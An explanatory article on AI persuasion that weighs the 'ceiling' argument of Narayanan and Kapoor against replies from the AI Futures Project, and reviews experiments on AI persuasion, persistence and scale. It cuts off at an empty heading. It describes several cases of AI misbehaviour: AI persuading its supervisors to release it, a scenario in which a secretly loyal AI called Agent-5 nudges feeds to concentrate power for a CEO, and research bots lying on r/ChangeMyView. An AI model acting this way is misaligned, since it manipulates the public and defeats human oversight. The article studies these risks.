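# AI persuasion through scale, repetition and relationships

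## The claim that human persuasion is near its limit, and the reply to it

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe or do. Most of the systems involved are chatbots built on large language models, programs that learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. The software that picks posts for social media feeds also counts, since it can shift opinions without arguing. Advertisers, political campaigns and fraudsters have obvious uses for these systems. AI safety researchers also worry that a system that could talk people into almost anything could talk its way past the people who supervise it, and would give its owner a new kind of political power.

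People who study AI disagree about whether anyone could build such a system, and two groups have come to represent the two sides. The first is Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote "AI as Normal Technology", an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They expect AI to change society roughly as electricity did, over decades and under human control. The second is the AI Futures Project, whose scenario forecasters include the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and the blogger Scott Alexander. They are known for *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon outdo people at everything that matters.

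### What Narayanan and Kapoor claim

Narayanan and Kapoor start from chess, where machines easily beat people because the game rewards fast calculation and people calculate slowly. They think few real-world tasks are like this. Many other tasks, they write, have a high "irreducible error", meaning "unavoidable error due to the inherent stochasticity of the phenomenon" (stochasticity is randomness), and "human performance is essentially near that limit". They include forecasting and persuasion among these tasks. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". This ceiling argument holds that people are already about as good at persuasion as anything can be, so AI cannot do much better.

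Irreducible error is easiest to see in forecasting, where there is a formula for it. Forecasters often grade themselves with the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability they gave and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not). Low scores are good. Suppose an event really has a 70% chance. A perfect forecaster says 0.7 every time and still scores, on average, 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. More generally, someone who says q when the true chance is p will average

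p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The p(1 − p) part is the irreducible error, so skill can only shrink the (q − p)² part. A forecaster who says 0.6 in this example scores 0.22, which is 0.01 worse than the best possible score. If good human forecasters are already that close, even a very capable machine can barely do better.

Persuasion has no such formula, and Narayanan and Kapoor do not explain how the idea applies to it. Presumably the random part is everything a persuader cannot control, such as the listener's mood or what a friend tells them that evening. This randomness makes it hard to predict whether a particular listener will be persuaded, but it does not by itself limit how far the average listener's views move, which the ceiling argument also requires.

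Narayanan came closer to asserting a limit in a debate with Kokotajlo on the Limitless Podcast. He said that most tasks are like writing and unlike chess. Writers, he argued, run into disagreement over what good writing is, and into gaps in their knowledge of the world that only real experience, including experiments on people, would fill. When the aim is to persuade, he said, "there's only so much that you can make a piece of text persuasive". This claim is broader than the written version, since it covers any persuasive text and doesn't mention self-interest. But it concerns a single piece of text, and doesn't address the effect of a thousand pieces, or of one correspondent who writes every day for a year.

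The written version of the prediction has several qualifications that affect what would refute it. It compares AI with trained humans, "particularly teams of humans and especially if augmented with simple automated tools". An AI that is more persuasive than a random volunteer in an online experiment therefore doesn't refute it. A fair test would compare the AI with something like a campaign's professional staff using their polling software.

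Narayanan and Kapoor also insist on the self-interest condition, which they call critical and often underappreciated. They give the example of a published evaluation of dangerous capabilities in frontier models. Some of its persuasion tests only asked people whether they believed a claim after talking to the AI, so they had nothing to lose. In other tests they had little to lose, such as a £20 bonus they could give to charity, and people give to charity without being persuaded by an AI. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that such tests are not necessarily evidence about whether AI could get someone to do something dangerous. This is a fair criticism of the tests, but the self-interest condition also narrows their own prediction considerably. Plenty of worrying influence, such as changing a vote or a regulator's opinion of a company, doesn't require people to act against their interests in any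 way they would notice.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their prediction needs some care to make precise, because it is unclear how much to allow for "well-known but minor human limitations". Their examples are poor calibration in forecasting, meaning being too sure or not sure enough, and limited patience in persuasion. A human persuader gets tired, has other appointments, and eventually gives up on stubborn people. This limitation is minor in a ten-minute conversation, but over a year of daily conversations it might account for most of the difference between a human persuader and a machine.

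The essay presents all of this as a prediction. Its stated aim is to set out a worldview rather than to answer objections point by point, and the passage does not measure how close trained persuaders come to any limit. The next section covers later experiments that bear on the question.

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about persuasion supports their argument about control. People who expect superintelligence, an AI far beyond every human at thinking, often picture the control problem as keeping such a system confined, which would fail if it could persuade any guard to release it. If AI systems turn out no more capable than people who have AI help, Narayanan and Kapoor argue, the problem becomes "much more tractable, especially if superhuman persuasion turns out to be an unfounded concern". They list fairly ordinary engineering measures: audits before release, monitoring during use, circuit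 breakers that stop a system when it crosses a set threshold, and a rule that each program gets only the access it needs. People design and run these measures, so a system that could reliably persuade those people would undo them.

The word "especially" signals that the persuasion claim is additional support for the conclusion, which rests mainly on the wider claim that AI will not leave assisted humans behind. Evidence that AI persuades better than trained teams would therefore weaken the case for easy control but not refute it. Narayanan and Kapoor also do not think AI's influence on people is harmless. Their list of large but non-catastrophic risks includes the concentration of power, the erosion of social trust and the pollution of the information ecosystem.

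### The reply from human talent

The scenario forecasters replied later in 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which disputes six of the essay's theses in turn. Persuasion comes up under the third, on whether superintelligence is possible. They accept that some error is irreducible and "see no reason to place this at the human level". They argue from the spread of human talent. The most skilled person in a village of 100 loses to the most skilled person in a city of a million, who loses to the best in the world, and someone with better tools then beats them all.

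Most of the reply is about forecasting, where history gives it decent support. An observer in 1980 would have put the human limit at professional pundits. By 2010 it would have been the "superforecasters", the small group of unusually accurate predictors whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified, and by 2020 teams of them. Only three sentences directly address the persuasion claim, and none of them discusses scale. Their argument is that someone who had only ever seen their native village could not have predicted Steve Jobs or Ronald Reagan, so there is no reason to put the limit at the best persuader anyone has met so far.

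Alexander gives a longer version on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, under the heading "Superpersuasion". He does not mention Narayanan and Kapoor there, and he says the opinions are his own and not necessarily the team's. He argues from the shape of a bell curve. If a law of nature capped human running speed at 15 miles per hour, many good athletes would reach about 15 and nobody would stand out. Instead, Usain Bolt is alone at the far end of the curve, so his speed reflects how many people there are to draw from, and the physical limit on speed is much higher. Alexander thinks charisma works the same way. Bill Clinton is also at the far end of the curve, and it would be a "crazy coincidence" if the limit of possible charisma were exactly at his level.

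Kokotajlo made a similar argument in the podcast debate, but his conclusion depended on how performance is distributed. If the very best people are far ahead of ordinary professionals, the limit probably lies some way beyond the best person yet observed, whereas if performance clusters near the top, that is evidence of a limit close by. He was talking about things like building rockets, and he agreed that the answer differs from field to field. He allowed that writing might have a hard limit, in which case a superintelligence would be only slightly better than the best human writers.

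That condition is the weakest part of the reply when applied to persuasion, because nobody in this exchange shows how persuasive results are distributed. A few people are famous for charisma, but fame is a poor measure of how many minds someone changed, and it would take measurements of actual effects to see whether the top persuaders are clustered or spread out. Bolt runs against air resistance and his own muscles, whereas a persuader works on a listener who has reasons of their own and can walk away, so more skill may stop helping after a while. A commenter on the AI Futures Project post, who agrees with its overall case, also objected that the examples from athletics suggest diminishing gains, which is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

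The talent reply shows that there is no special reason to put the ceiling exactly at the best human, but not how much higher it could be. Alexander seems aware of this. He describes the team as "weakly predicting" that superhuman persuasion is possible, after some debate over whether to include it, and adds that the scenario would not change much if it were impossible.

### Where the reply about other channels comes from

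That last remark suggests a different reply. Even if no AI ever wins a single conversation more reliably than a trained human team, AI might still gain dangerous influence by holding millions of conversations at once, keeping up a relationship for years, becoming a trusted adviser to a few powerful people, or deciding what everyone reads. This is probably the more serious challenge to Narayanan and Kapoor, since it accepts their premise. It is surprisingly hard to find written down as a reply to them. Parts of it appear in several texts, some by the forecasters and some by people close to them, but most of these texts were written to address other questions.

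The oldest piece is *Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020), an essay labelled "speculation" that considered how AI might help people persuade others well before anything like superintelligence exists. Kokotajlo's examples included analysers that test and target propaganda, feeds that choose people's news, chatbots with millions of daily users, and "coaches" that read a conversation and tell the user what to say next. He thought that persuasion had a lot of room to grow, because some strategies take more trial and error than any individual can do, but a system could learn them from millions of past conversations.

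Kokotajlo wrote that progress in persuasion tools would probably be gradual and slow, that defences would improve too, and that society's collective ability to reason would worsen, "but not a massive" amount. He thought it unlikely that AI propaganda would drive the world mad. But he argued that small changes matter when they apply everywhere, so a tool that makes a political idea spread 10% better, or a request 30% more likely to succeed, is a big deal even if nobody on the receiving end feels overpowered. He guessed that powerful tools would leave the world with fewer and stronger ideologies. This is the core of the argument about scale, and he made it more than four years before the essay it is now used to answer. He put only a 5% credence on the problem being more important than AI alignment, the work of giving AI systems the goals their makers intend.

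The 2025 post by the AI Futures Project makes three relevant remarks outside its passage on persuasion. In one, near the end, the forecasters suppose that Narayanan and Kapoor are right and superintelligence is impossible. Humanity, they write, would still face beings as capable as the brightest humans (they mention Einstein, Mozart and Machiavelli), "operating many times faster than us and mass-produceable at will". The danger would then come from the AIs' speed and number rather than from superhuman ability. However, the forecasters are discussing whether to prepare early for distant risks, and only the mention of Machiavelli hints at persuasion.

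Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals, courts and other cautious institutions to slow the adoption of AI. The forecasters answer that their scenario depends mostly on adoption by the AI laboratories themselves, the government (especially politicians and their staff) and the military. They expect laboratories with superintelligence to use it for "influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape", and they describe a feedback loop in which AI's influence loosens regulation and looser regulation leads to more capable AI. If they are right, a few hundred officials' resistance to persuasion matters more than the average citizen's.

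The third comes from their discussion of learning. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that new social knowledge requires experiments on people, which societies will not allow to scale up quickly. The forecasters note that ChatGPT already has a few hundred million conversations a day, and ask how efficiently it would have to learn to extract something useful from them. Here the many conversations make the AI a better persuader, whereas in the sentence about mass production they only give it more people to persuade.

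In his "Superpersuasion" passage in Astral Codex Ten, Alexander argues that AI persuasion would still be impressive even if its limit were "only" the level of top humans. One system could combine the charm of a Clinton, the strategic sense of a Bismarck and the following of a Taylor Swift. It could also adapt to its audience, since a reader who would never fall for Steve Jobs has a favourite writer or influencer they would fall for. Alexander also thinks that whoever controls a superpersuasive AI would have unprecedented political power, though this assumes that AI can exceed the level of top humans. He belongs to the team, but his disclaimer means that none of this should count as its agreed view.

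AI 2027 relies on persuasion less than its reputation might suggest. In the summary of its darker ending, the AI uses "superhuman planning and persuasion capabilities" to make its rollout go smoothly, so the ceiling argument does apply. But the story depends at least as much on what the humans already wanted. The government and the company wanted to deploy the AI because they feared China, and the story describes convincing them as not very difficult.

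The two groups have also debated directly. Kokotajlo and Lifland each debated Kapoor, and Kokotajlo came close to making the reply from numbers in an exchange with Narayanan on the Limitless Podcast. He asked listeners to imagine an alien species landing on Earth, only a little better than the best humans at everything, "and there's a million of them", with a population that doubles every six months. Earlier he had predicted that companies with superintelligence would lobby the government to let them use it freely, and would win by pointing to China. Neither remark is specifically about AI persuading people. In his prediction the companies do the lobbying, and he expects their argument to work for political reasons.

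Narayanan replied to the aliens example that people can choose not to let whole groups of AI systems act unsupervised. He also objected to setting humans against AI, because this assumes that all the systems push toward the same goal. He said it would be better to build them so that one AI is the best defence against another. And where a task has inherent limits, he thinks that using many AIs brings only a slight gain. Kokotajlo had conceded "massive diminishing returns" to running many copies in parallel, but he was talking about research, where a millionth researcher mostly repeats what others are doing. It is less clear that this applies to persuasion, because a million conversations with a million different people do not repeat one another in the same way. Narayanan's point about a common goal seems stronger, because the efforts of ten systems with ten owners might largely cancel out.

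*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (Kastner, 2025) gives the most explicit version of the reply. Alex Kastner describes himself as a contributor at the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario on its blog. In the story, an AI called Agent-5 is secretly loyal to the head of the company that made it. By late 2028, everyone ambitious takes advice from Agent-5 and has it write their speeches, and it does this a little better for the chief executive and his allies. It also runs or codes most social media feeds and gently promotes good news about him. Agent-5 does not give any single person an overwhelming sales pitch.

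In the comments, readers asked whether such small pushes could decide who holds power. Kastner replied by pointing to an earlier comment from "Daniel", in which Agent-5 is spread across many places and can "nudge things all over the internet". People attribute that line to Kokotajlo on the basis of Kastner's second-hand account, which gives only a first name. Another comment in the thread, quite possibly the one Kastner meant, says that Agent-5 would need only the political skill of a top human, just as a million robots could defeat an army as merely expert fighters, while a lone robot would have to be vastly superhuman. Kastner is more cautious. He had imagined an AI that was superhuman at politics, but tentatively thinks that top-human skill would already give it a good chance if it also knew what every important person wants and could have "a coordinated influence on all these human actors".

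In the thread under the AI Futures Project scenario, one commenter guessed that Agent-5's subtle actions would give it a position not much stronger than TikTok's a few years earlier, and doubted that TikTok could ever have put a much more pro-Beijing candidate in power. The commenter argued that many strong forces already push for many different people, and that an effort big enough to overcome them would be obvious to those who were losing. Another commenter thought a step was missing, because there is plenty of research on nudging large categories of people but none that shows an AI getting a particular person to do a particular thing. Both objections are informal, but they are better targeted than most because they would hold even if the ceiling argument failed.

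None of these texts combines these points into a single reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. The forecasters supply the talent argument, the remark about mass production, the focus on a few institutions and Kokotajlo's early essay. Kastner makes the clearest claim that top-human skill could be enough, given coordination, but does so in a comment and qualifies it with "tentatively". The argument is still good even though nobody has written a definitive version, but it isn't a settled position that the forecasters have defended in detail.

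### Four channels and the terms for them

The reply involves four channels of influence, which need different evidence. Scale means talking to very many people at the same time. Long relationships include those with companion AIs, chatbots with which people keep up a continuing social or emotional relationship. Any influence a companion AI has can build up over months. Narayanan expects people to take up AI companions before AI disrupts the economy. Influence on key decision-makers requires only access to the few people whose choices bind everyone else. Information control means gaining influence by choosing, ranking, summarising or leaving out what people see, without arguing with them.

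We use four terms to compare these with the ceiling argument. The per-conversation effect is the average change in belief or behaviour that one conversation causes, compared with a control group that did not have it. Superhuman persuasion means a larger effect than the best trained humans achieve under the same conditions, so an AI that changes more minds only because it talks to more people does not qualify. Persistence is the share of the change that remains after a stated time. Reach is the number of people who take part, which is usually far smaller than the number who could be contacted.

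In a hypothetical campaign, a million people each have one conversation with an AI, which raises support for a policy by 2 percentage points on average. If half of that effect remains after a month, the campaign has 10,000 more supporters at that point. An equally skilled human team would have gained as many from the same million listeners, so the AI's only advantage in this case would be in getting the million conversations.

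The multiplication doesn't account for correlated influence, in which many contacts push people the same way because one system or owner controls them. A million human canvassers would quarrel, improvise and sometimes talk to the press, whereas copies of one model might not. A small bias in that model would also reach every listener at once.

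## What one conversation changes and what repetition adds

That example used a 2-point effect to keep the arithmetic simple. In experiments, one AI conversation shifts political opinions by several times that much on the day, and roughly 2 points remain about ten months later. Both figures matter because repetition can only build on what remains from the last conversation.

### AI against expert persuaders

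*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the fairest test so far of whether AI can persuade better than trained people. The team, mostly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (a government research body), ran four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. They preregistered all four, publishing their plans before collecting the data.

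In the first three experiments, people from an online research panel rated their agreement with one of ten positions on UK policy, from 0 to 100. They then had a text chat, typically about 14 minutes long, with a person or an AI, and rated the position again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. The AI persuaders were chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to rely on information. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political. Comparing the others with this group gives the per-conversation effect, in percentage points.

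The researchers tried hard to find and prepare people who could match the AI. Besides ordinary members of the public, they recruited roughly the top tenth of 1,154 competitors in a four-round persuasion tournament and 56 elite debaters. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which issues to use, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned after two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The researchers also recruited 19 professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations each.

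The AI beat all of them, as the estimates from Hackenburg and colleagues show:

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

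These results supply some of the evidence missing from Kokotajlo's argument about human talent. In this setting, the best people are not far ahead of ordinary professionals. The standard deviation between individual persuaders within a group was only about 0.7 points, and the researchers could detect no differences between individual elite debaters. By Kokotajlo's reasoning, such clustering is a sign of a nearby limit. There does seem to be a limit near the top human performers, but it applies to people typing in a chat window. The AI was well past it, with an effect of 13.9 points in the first two experiments, compared with 9.9 for the highest estimate for any individual human.

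In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers tried to persuade people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers increased the average gift by about 7p and the AI by about 21p. The AI persuaded somewhat more people to give and got larger gifts from those who did.

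Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to charity tests applies here in full. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, also thinks the donation result is overstated, because fractions of a pound may not tell us much about ordinary giving. Linch's best guess is that AIs are currently somewhere between the median person and the median professional at persuasion, including deception and relationship-building, mainly because AI's effects in the world look smaller than the experiments suggest. That impression is reasonable, but the effects would look small whether AIs were weak persuaders or strong ones that few people use.

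Linch also describes an experiment outside the laboratory, in which researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. The accounts ranked at the 98th percentile of the forum's users for persuasiveness. However, they lied freely, with one posing as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor, so the comparison with honest users isn't fair, though someone running a real influence campaign might lie too.

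Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments also differ from the comparison Narayanan and Kapoor asked for, between AI and teams of people using simple tools. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, and their software stopped humans from typing while they waited for a reply. Staff in a campaign office could paste from a shared file of prepared answers and type while they waited.

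### Where the AI's lead comes from

Those handicaps matter because most of the AI's advantage came from its speed. The elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. So in the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues added an AI limited to about 55 words per message, with a delay of about 92 seconds. The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6).

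At equal speed and length, the AI was about as persuasive as a coached champion debater, so it showed no superhuman persuasion under the definition that requires the same conditions for both. But nobody who deploys a chatbot will make it type slowly, and whether typing speed counts as one of Narayanan and Kapoor's "minor human limitations" is largely a matter of definition. The result might also be different in speech, because debaters normally talk, and talking is much faster than the roughly 35 words a minute they typed.

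Hackenburg and colleagues think the extra words persuade because they contain more factual claims. The unconstrained AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the constrained one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in average effect. When the researchers counted only accurate claims, the figure fell to 75%. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether people felt their partner had lied to them.

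The number of claims can't fully explain persuasiveness, though. Coaching led the debaters to make about 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies a total of between four and five. The constrained AI made more than twice as many but was only as persuasive as they were. Perhaps the debaters chose better claims, or made up the difference in some other way that a count of claims doesn't measure.

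*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) gives another reason to doubt that volume is decisive. It reports two experiments, with 2,193 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory, that removed one feature of an AI conversation at a time. Telling the AI to persuade without facts or arguments substantially reduced its effect. Halving the length of its replies did not, and neither did replacing the whole conversation with a single message tailored to the person's own reasons. The paper suggests that humans might be as persuasive as the AI if they could supply comparable evidence.

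The two sets of findings can be reconciled. If persuasion rises with the logarithm of the number of claims, the first dozen claims produce much of the effect. A rough calculation from Hackenburg and colleagues' numbers implies that halving the claims would reduce the effect by between a tenth and a fifth. Costello and colleagues planned their first experiment to detect a loss of half the effect, so they could easily have missed a loss that small. Also, a conspiracy believer has usually named specific reasons for the belief, so one relevant reply can answer them, whereas someone with a vague opinion on a policy might need to hear several arguments before one appeals. The AI's main advantage is probably that it can immediately produce relevant facts on any subject, and producing more of them helps a bit further.

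### What raises the effect, and the cost in accuracy

Most of what we know about making a chatbot more persuasive comes from an earlier and much larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. They had 76,977 UK adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, and measured opinions before and after. Without special training, the strongest models moved people by about 9 to 12 points. Reading a 200-word AI-written message moved people by 6 or 7 points, and a conversation moved them about 3 points more than that.

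Telling the model to use facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, the largest gain from any of the eight strategies tested. Some methods with a good reputation among human persuaders did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could, including moral reframing (recasting an issue in terms of the listener's values) and deep canvassing (listening and exchanging personal stories). Larger models were more persuasive, but by only about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used in training. The later training that shapes a model's behaviour mattered more, since two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points.

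The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, and sent that one. This added 2.3 points for the open models they tested, which anyone can download and modify, but only about 0.6 for commercial ones. Personalisation added 0.4 points on average and never more than 1. This is evidence against Alexander's idea that an AI would gain a lot by finding the particular style each reader is vulnerable to. However, the personal information consisted of a few demographic facts and a statement of the person's views, and a system with years of someone's messages would have much more to use.

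When Hackenburg and colleagues combined the best settings, the estimated effect rose to 15.9 points overall, and to 26.1 among people who had initially disagreed. About 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The newer version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use facts, and 78% of the time otherwise, presumably because a model that has to keep producing facts runs out of good ones. Inaccuracy does not seem to help persuasion in itself. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

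An effect on opinions may also be a poor guide to what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found no correlation between changes in attitudes and changes in behaviour, such as signing petitions, across 15 combinations of model and type of conversation. The fact-heavy strategy was among the best at changing opinions and the worst at getting people to act. So the 13-point effects in the table don't imply effects of the same size on votes or any other action.

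### How much survives

In the earlier project, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with people one month after a conversation with GPT-4o and found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained. In the later experiments, 2,782 people rated the same positions again in September 2026, between five and ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, so about 14% of it remained. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared after four and a half months, when people received a new £1 and chose again.

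This follow-up wasn't preregistered, but it counts against the idea that people had only told the researchers what they seemed to want to hear, since they would have had little reason to repeat it ten months later. The AI also kept at least as large a share of its effect as human argument did, which suggests that many facts delivered quickly don't leave a shallower impression.

How long the effects of a conversation last varies a great deal with what it was trying to change. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 1,104 Democrats had a five-minute chat with a bot that discussed either cats and dogs or how Republicans think about environmental policy. The chat about Republicans made people feel warmer towards them, but most of the effect had gone within a week. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), the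 effect on people's willingness to admit they might be wrong was just as large after 14 days. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) also reports effects after two weeks, though from only 47 people. In experiments published by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in 2024, GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the reduction was still there two months later. It is plausible that feelings fade quickly while a specific fact can settle a specific question for good, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

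### Repeated statements

Even without any argument, people tend to judge a statement as truer if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) describes the founding experiment, which Hasher and colleagues published in 1977. College students rated the validity of 60 statements in each of three sessions, two weeks apart. Some statements came up every time and others only once. The students gave the repeated statements higher ratings, whether they were true or false. The usual explanation is fluency, meaning that people process a familiar sentence more easily and take this ease as a sign of truth.

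A 2010 meta-analysis by Dechêne and colleagues put the average effect of repetition at half a standard deviation, according to *CogBias* (2026), which also notes that the effect can appear even when people know better. That is moderate by the standards of psychology, and impressive given that repetition adds no evidence.

The effect of repetition has limits. It is usually tested with statements that are neither obviously true nor obviously false, such as the claim that orchids grew wild on every continent. A voter's opinion on immigration is much more firmly held. *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (2023) summarises earlier experiments, which found that more exposures strengthen the effect and a longer gap before the test weakens it. If people have to judge whether a statement is true when they first see it, repetition no longer raises their rating. It is also unclear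 how much of the effect is specific to truth, since familiarity raises other ratings too, such as how much people like something.

With AI, the effect of repetition depends most on whether people are already judging if a claim is true. Someone arguing with a chatbot is already doing this, so repetition may add little. It should work better on claims that people read without questioning, such as a phrase that appears in every summary they see.

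### Repeated conversations

There is little evidence so far on whether the effects of persuasion accumulate over several conversations. In *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026), 403 people each took three turns in a chat with an AI, and the views they expressed moved towards the AI's position from round to round, though more slowly on political topics. But all three rounds took place in one short chat, so participants had no time to forget anything between them.

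*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the right design. In the study, 770 Italian adults each talked to one AI model about one topic (climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation) once a week for four weeks. After each session they reported how much their opinion had changed and how firmly they held their original arguments. The data are useful, but everyone talked to an AI, so the study cannot separate the effect of the conversations from changes that would have happened over those weeks anyway. The models were also told to point out fallacies and keep to the subject, rather than to push everyone towards one position. And 2,644 people had registered, so the 770 who remained were probably more patient with chatbots than most.

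*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people for a month. In each session, people judged whether news items were real or fake, and an AI then argued with them when they were wrong. Their accuracy improved by 21% with the AI's help, but their unassisted accuracy on new items was 15.3% worse in week four than at the start. Each session used different news items, so the study does not show whether persuasion on a single issue accumulates. The decline in unassisted accuracy may mean that repetition makes people rely on the AI instead of their own judgment. If so, later conversations could be more persuasive than the first. However, a sample of 67 people is too small to provide strong evidence.

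A proper trial would randomly assign people to repeated persuasion on one issue, a single conversation, or no conversation, and follow them all for months. This seems feasible. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a three-week study that enrolled 1,400 people. Most were assigned 12 sessions with an AI, and 84% of that group completed all 12. The sessions were about personal advice, and the study did not measure persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as an open question raised by their own work.

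### A simple model of repeated contact

In the absence of such a trial, a simple model gives some idea of what repetition could do. Suppose each contact shifts someone's opinion by d points, and a fraction r of the accumulated shift survives until the next contact. The shift is d after the first contact and d + rd after the second. Continuing in this way, it approaches

d + rd + r²d + … = d/(1 − r).

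The following numbers are illustrative and don't come from any experiment. If each contact adds 3 points (d = 3) and 40% of the shift remains by the next contact (r = 0.4), the shift just after each contact is 3, 4.2, 4.7 and so on, approaching a limit of 5. If r is 0.8, the limit is 15, and it takes about 11 contacts to reach nine tenths of it. Once the shift is near its limit, it drops between contacts from about 5 to 2 in the first case and from about 15 to 12 in the second. If the contacts stop, it keeps falling.

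In this model, persistence can matter more than skill. To reach 15 points with r at 0.4, a persuader would need an effect of 9 points per contact, three times what it would need with r at 0.8. The easiest way to raise r is to come back sooner. The one-month figures of 36% to 42% correspond to an r of about 0.4 for monthly contact. If that loss happened at a steady rate, r would be about 0.8 for weekly contact. A persuader with no special talent could therefore triple its long-run effect by calling every week instead of every month, which a machine could do more easily than a person, who would find it tedious.

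The steady rate of fading is a simplification. If 60% of the remaining effect vanished every month, almost nothing would be left after ten months, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that 14% remained. Some part of the effect evidently fades very slowly. If that 14% were permanent and the rest faded quickly enough to match the one-month figures, a year of monthly 3-point contacts would produce an effect of nearly 9 points, compared with 5 under the formula. This calculation combines results from two studies with different models, so it is only a hint that the formula could be too low in this respect.

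Everything else that the formula leaves out makes its estimate too high. Its biggest flaw is assuming that the tenth contact moves people as much as the first. With the measured 12.9-point effect and r at about 0.8, it predicts a shift of more than 60 points on a 100-point scale, and it is hard to believe that most people would move that far on most issues. People who have already been persuaded have less room to move. The combined settings in the earlier Hackenburg project moved people who initially disagreed by 26.1 points, compared with an average of 15.9. A persuader that relies on facts also uses up its best ones early. Suppose that no amount of contact could move someone more than 20 points, and that each contact closes 15% of the remaining gap. The first contact still adds 3 points, but with r at 0.8 the limit falls from 15 points to about 9. With r at 0.4 it falls only from 5 to about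 4.5, so saturation lowers the estimate most for frequent contact, where the formula predicted the largest effect.

People can also learn to resist persuasion, although this seems to depend on what they learn. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, telling people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds did not weaken its effect. But *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that an AI corrected people's misconceptions less successfully after they had read that it was politically biased. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a general warning before the conversation helped people resist. Someone who hears from the same system every week has more opportunities to notice that it always takes the same side. Once they do, d may shrink with each contact, or they may stop replying.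 Emotional attachment to the system could have the opposite effect.

Finally, the formula assumes that nobody else is trying to persuade the listener. In real political disputes, people also hear from the other side, which can use AI too. If a rival shifts the same person back 2 points for every 3 gained, each round of contact adds only 1 point, and with r at 0.8 the limit is 5 points instead of 15. If the rival had equal skill and access, the limit would be zero.

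## Talking to millions of people at once

A persuader that moves each person only slightly can still change a great many people if it reaches enough of them. The total is

people changed = eligible population × share reached × net effect.

The net effect of a conversation counts only the persuasion that lasts until it matters, minus any people pushed the other way. Suppose an AI talks with 10% of the voters in a country with 100 million voters, and leaves a net shift of 2 percentage points among them. That is 100,000,000 × 0.10 × 0.02 = 200,000 votes. If all of these would otherwise have gone to the other side, the gap between the two sides changes by 400,000 votes, or 0.4% of the electorate. That could decide a close election, though most elections aren't that close.

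Human canvassers could win the same votes, given enough time. At 20 conversations a day, ten million conversations would take 500,000 working days, or ten weeks for 10,000 canvassers. At an assumed wage of $200 a day, that would cost $100 million, or $500 per vote. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) put the computing cost of an AI conversation at about 5 cents. Ten million conversations would then cost $500,000, or $2.50 per vote. The full cost would be much higher, because it includes finding ten million people willing to discuss politics with a chatbot.

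### What it costs to change an opinion

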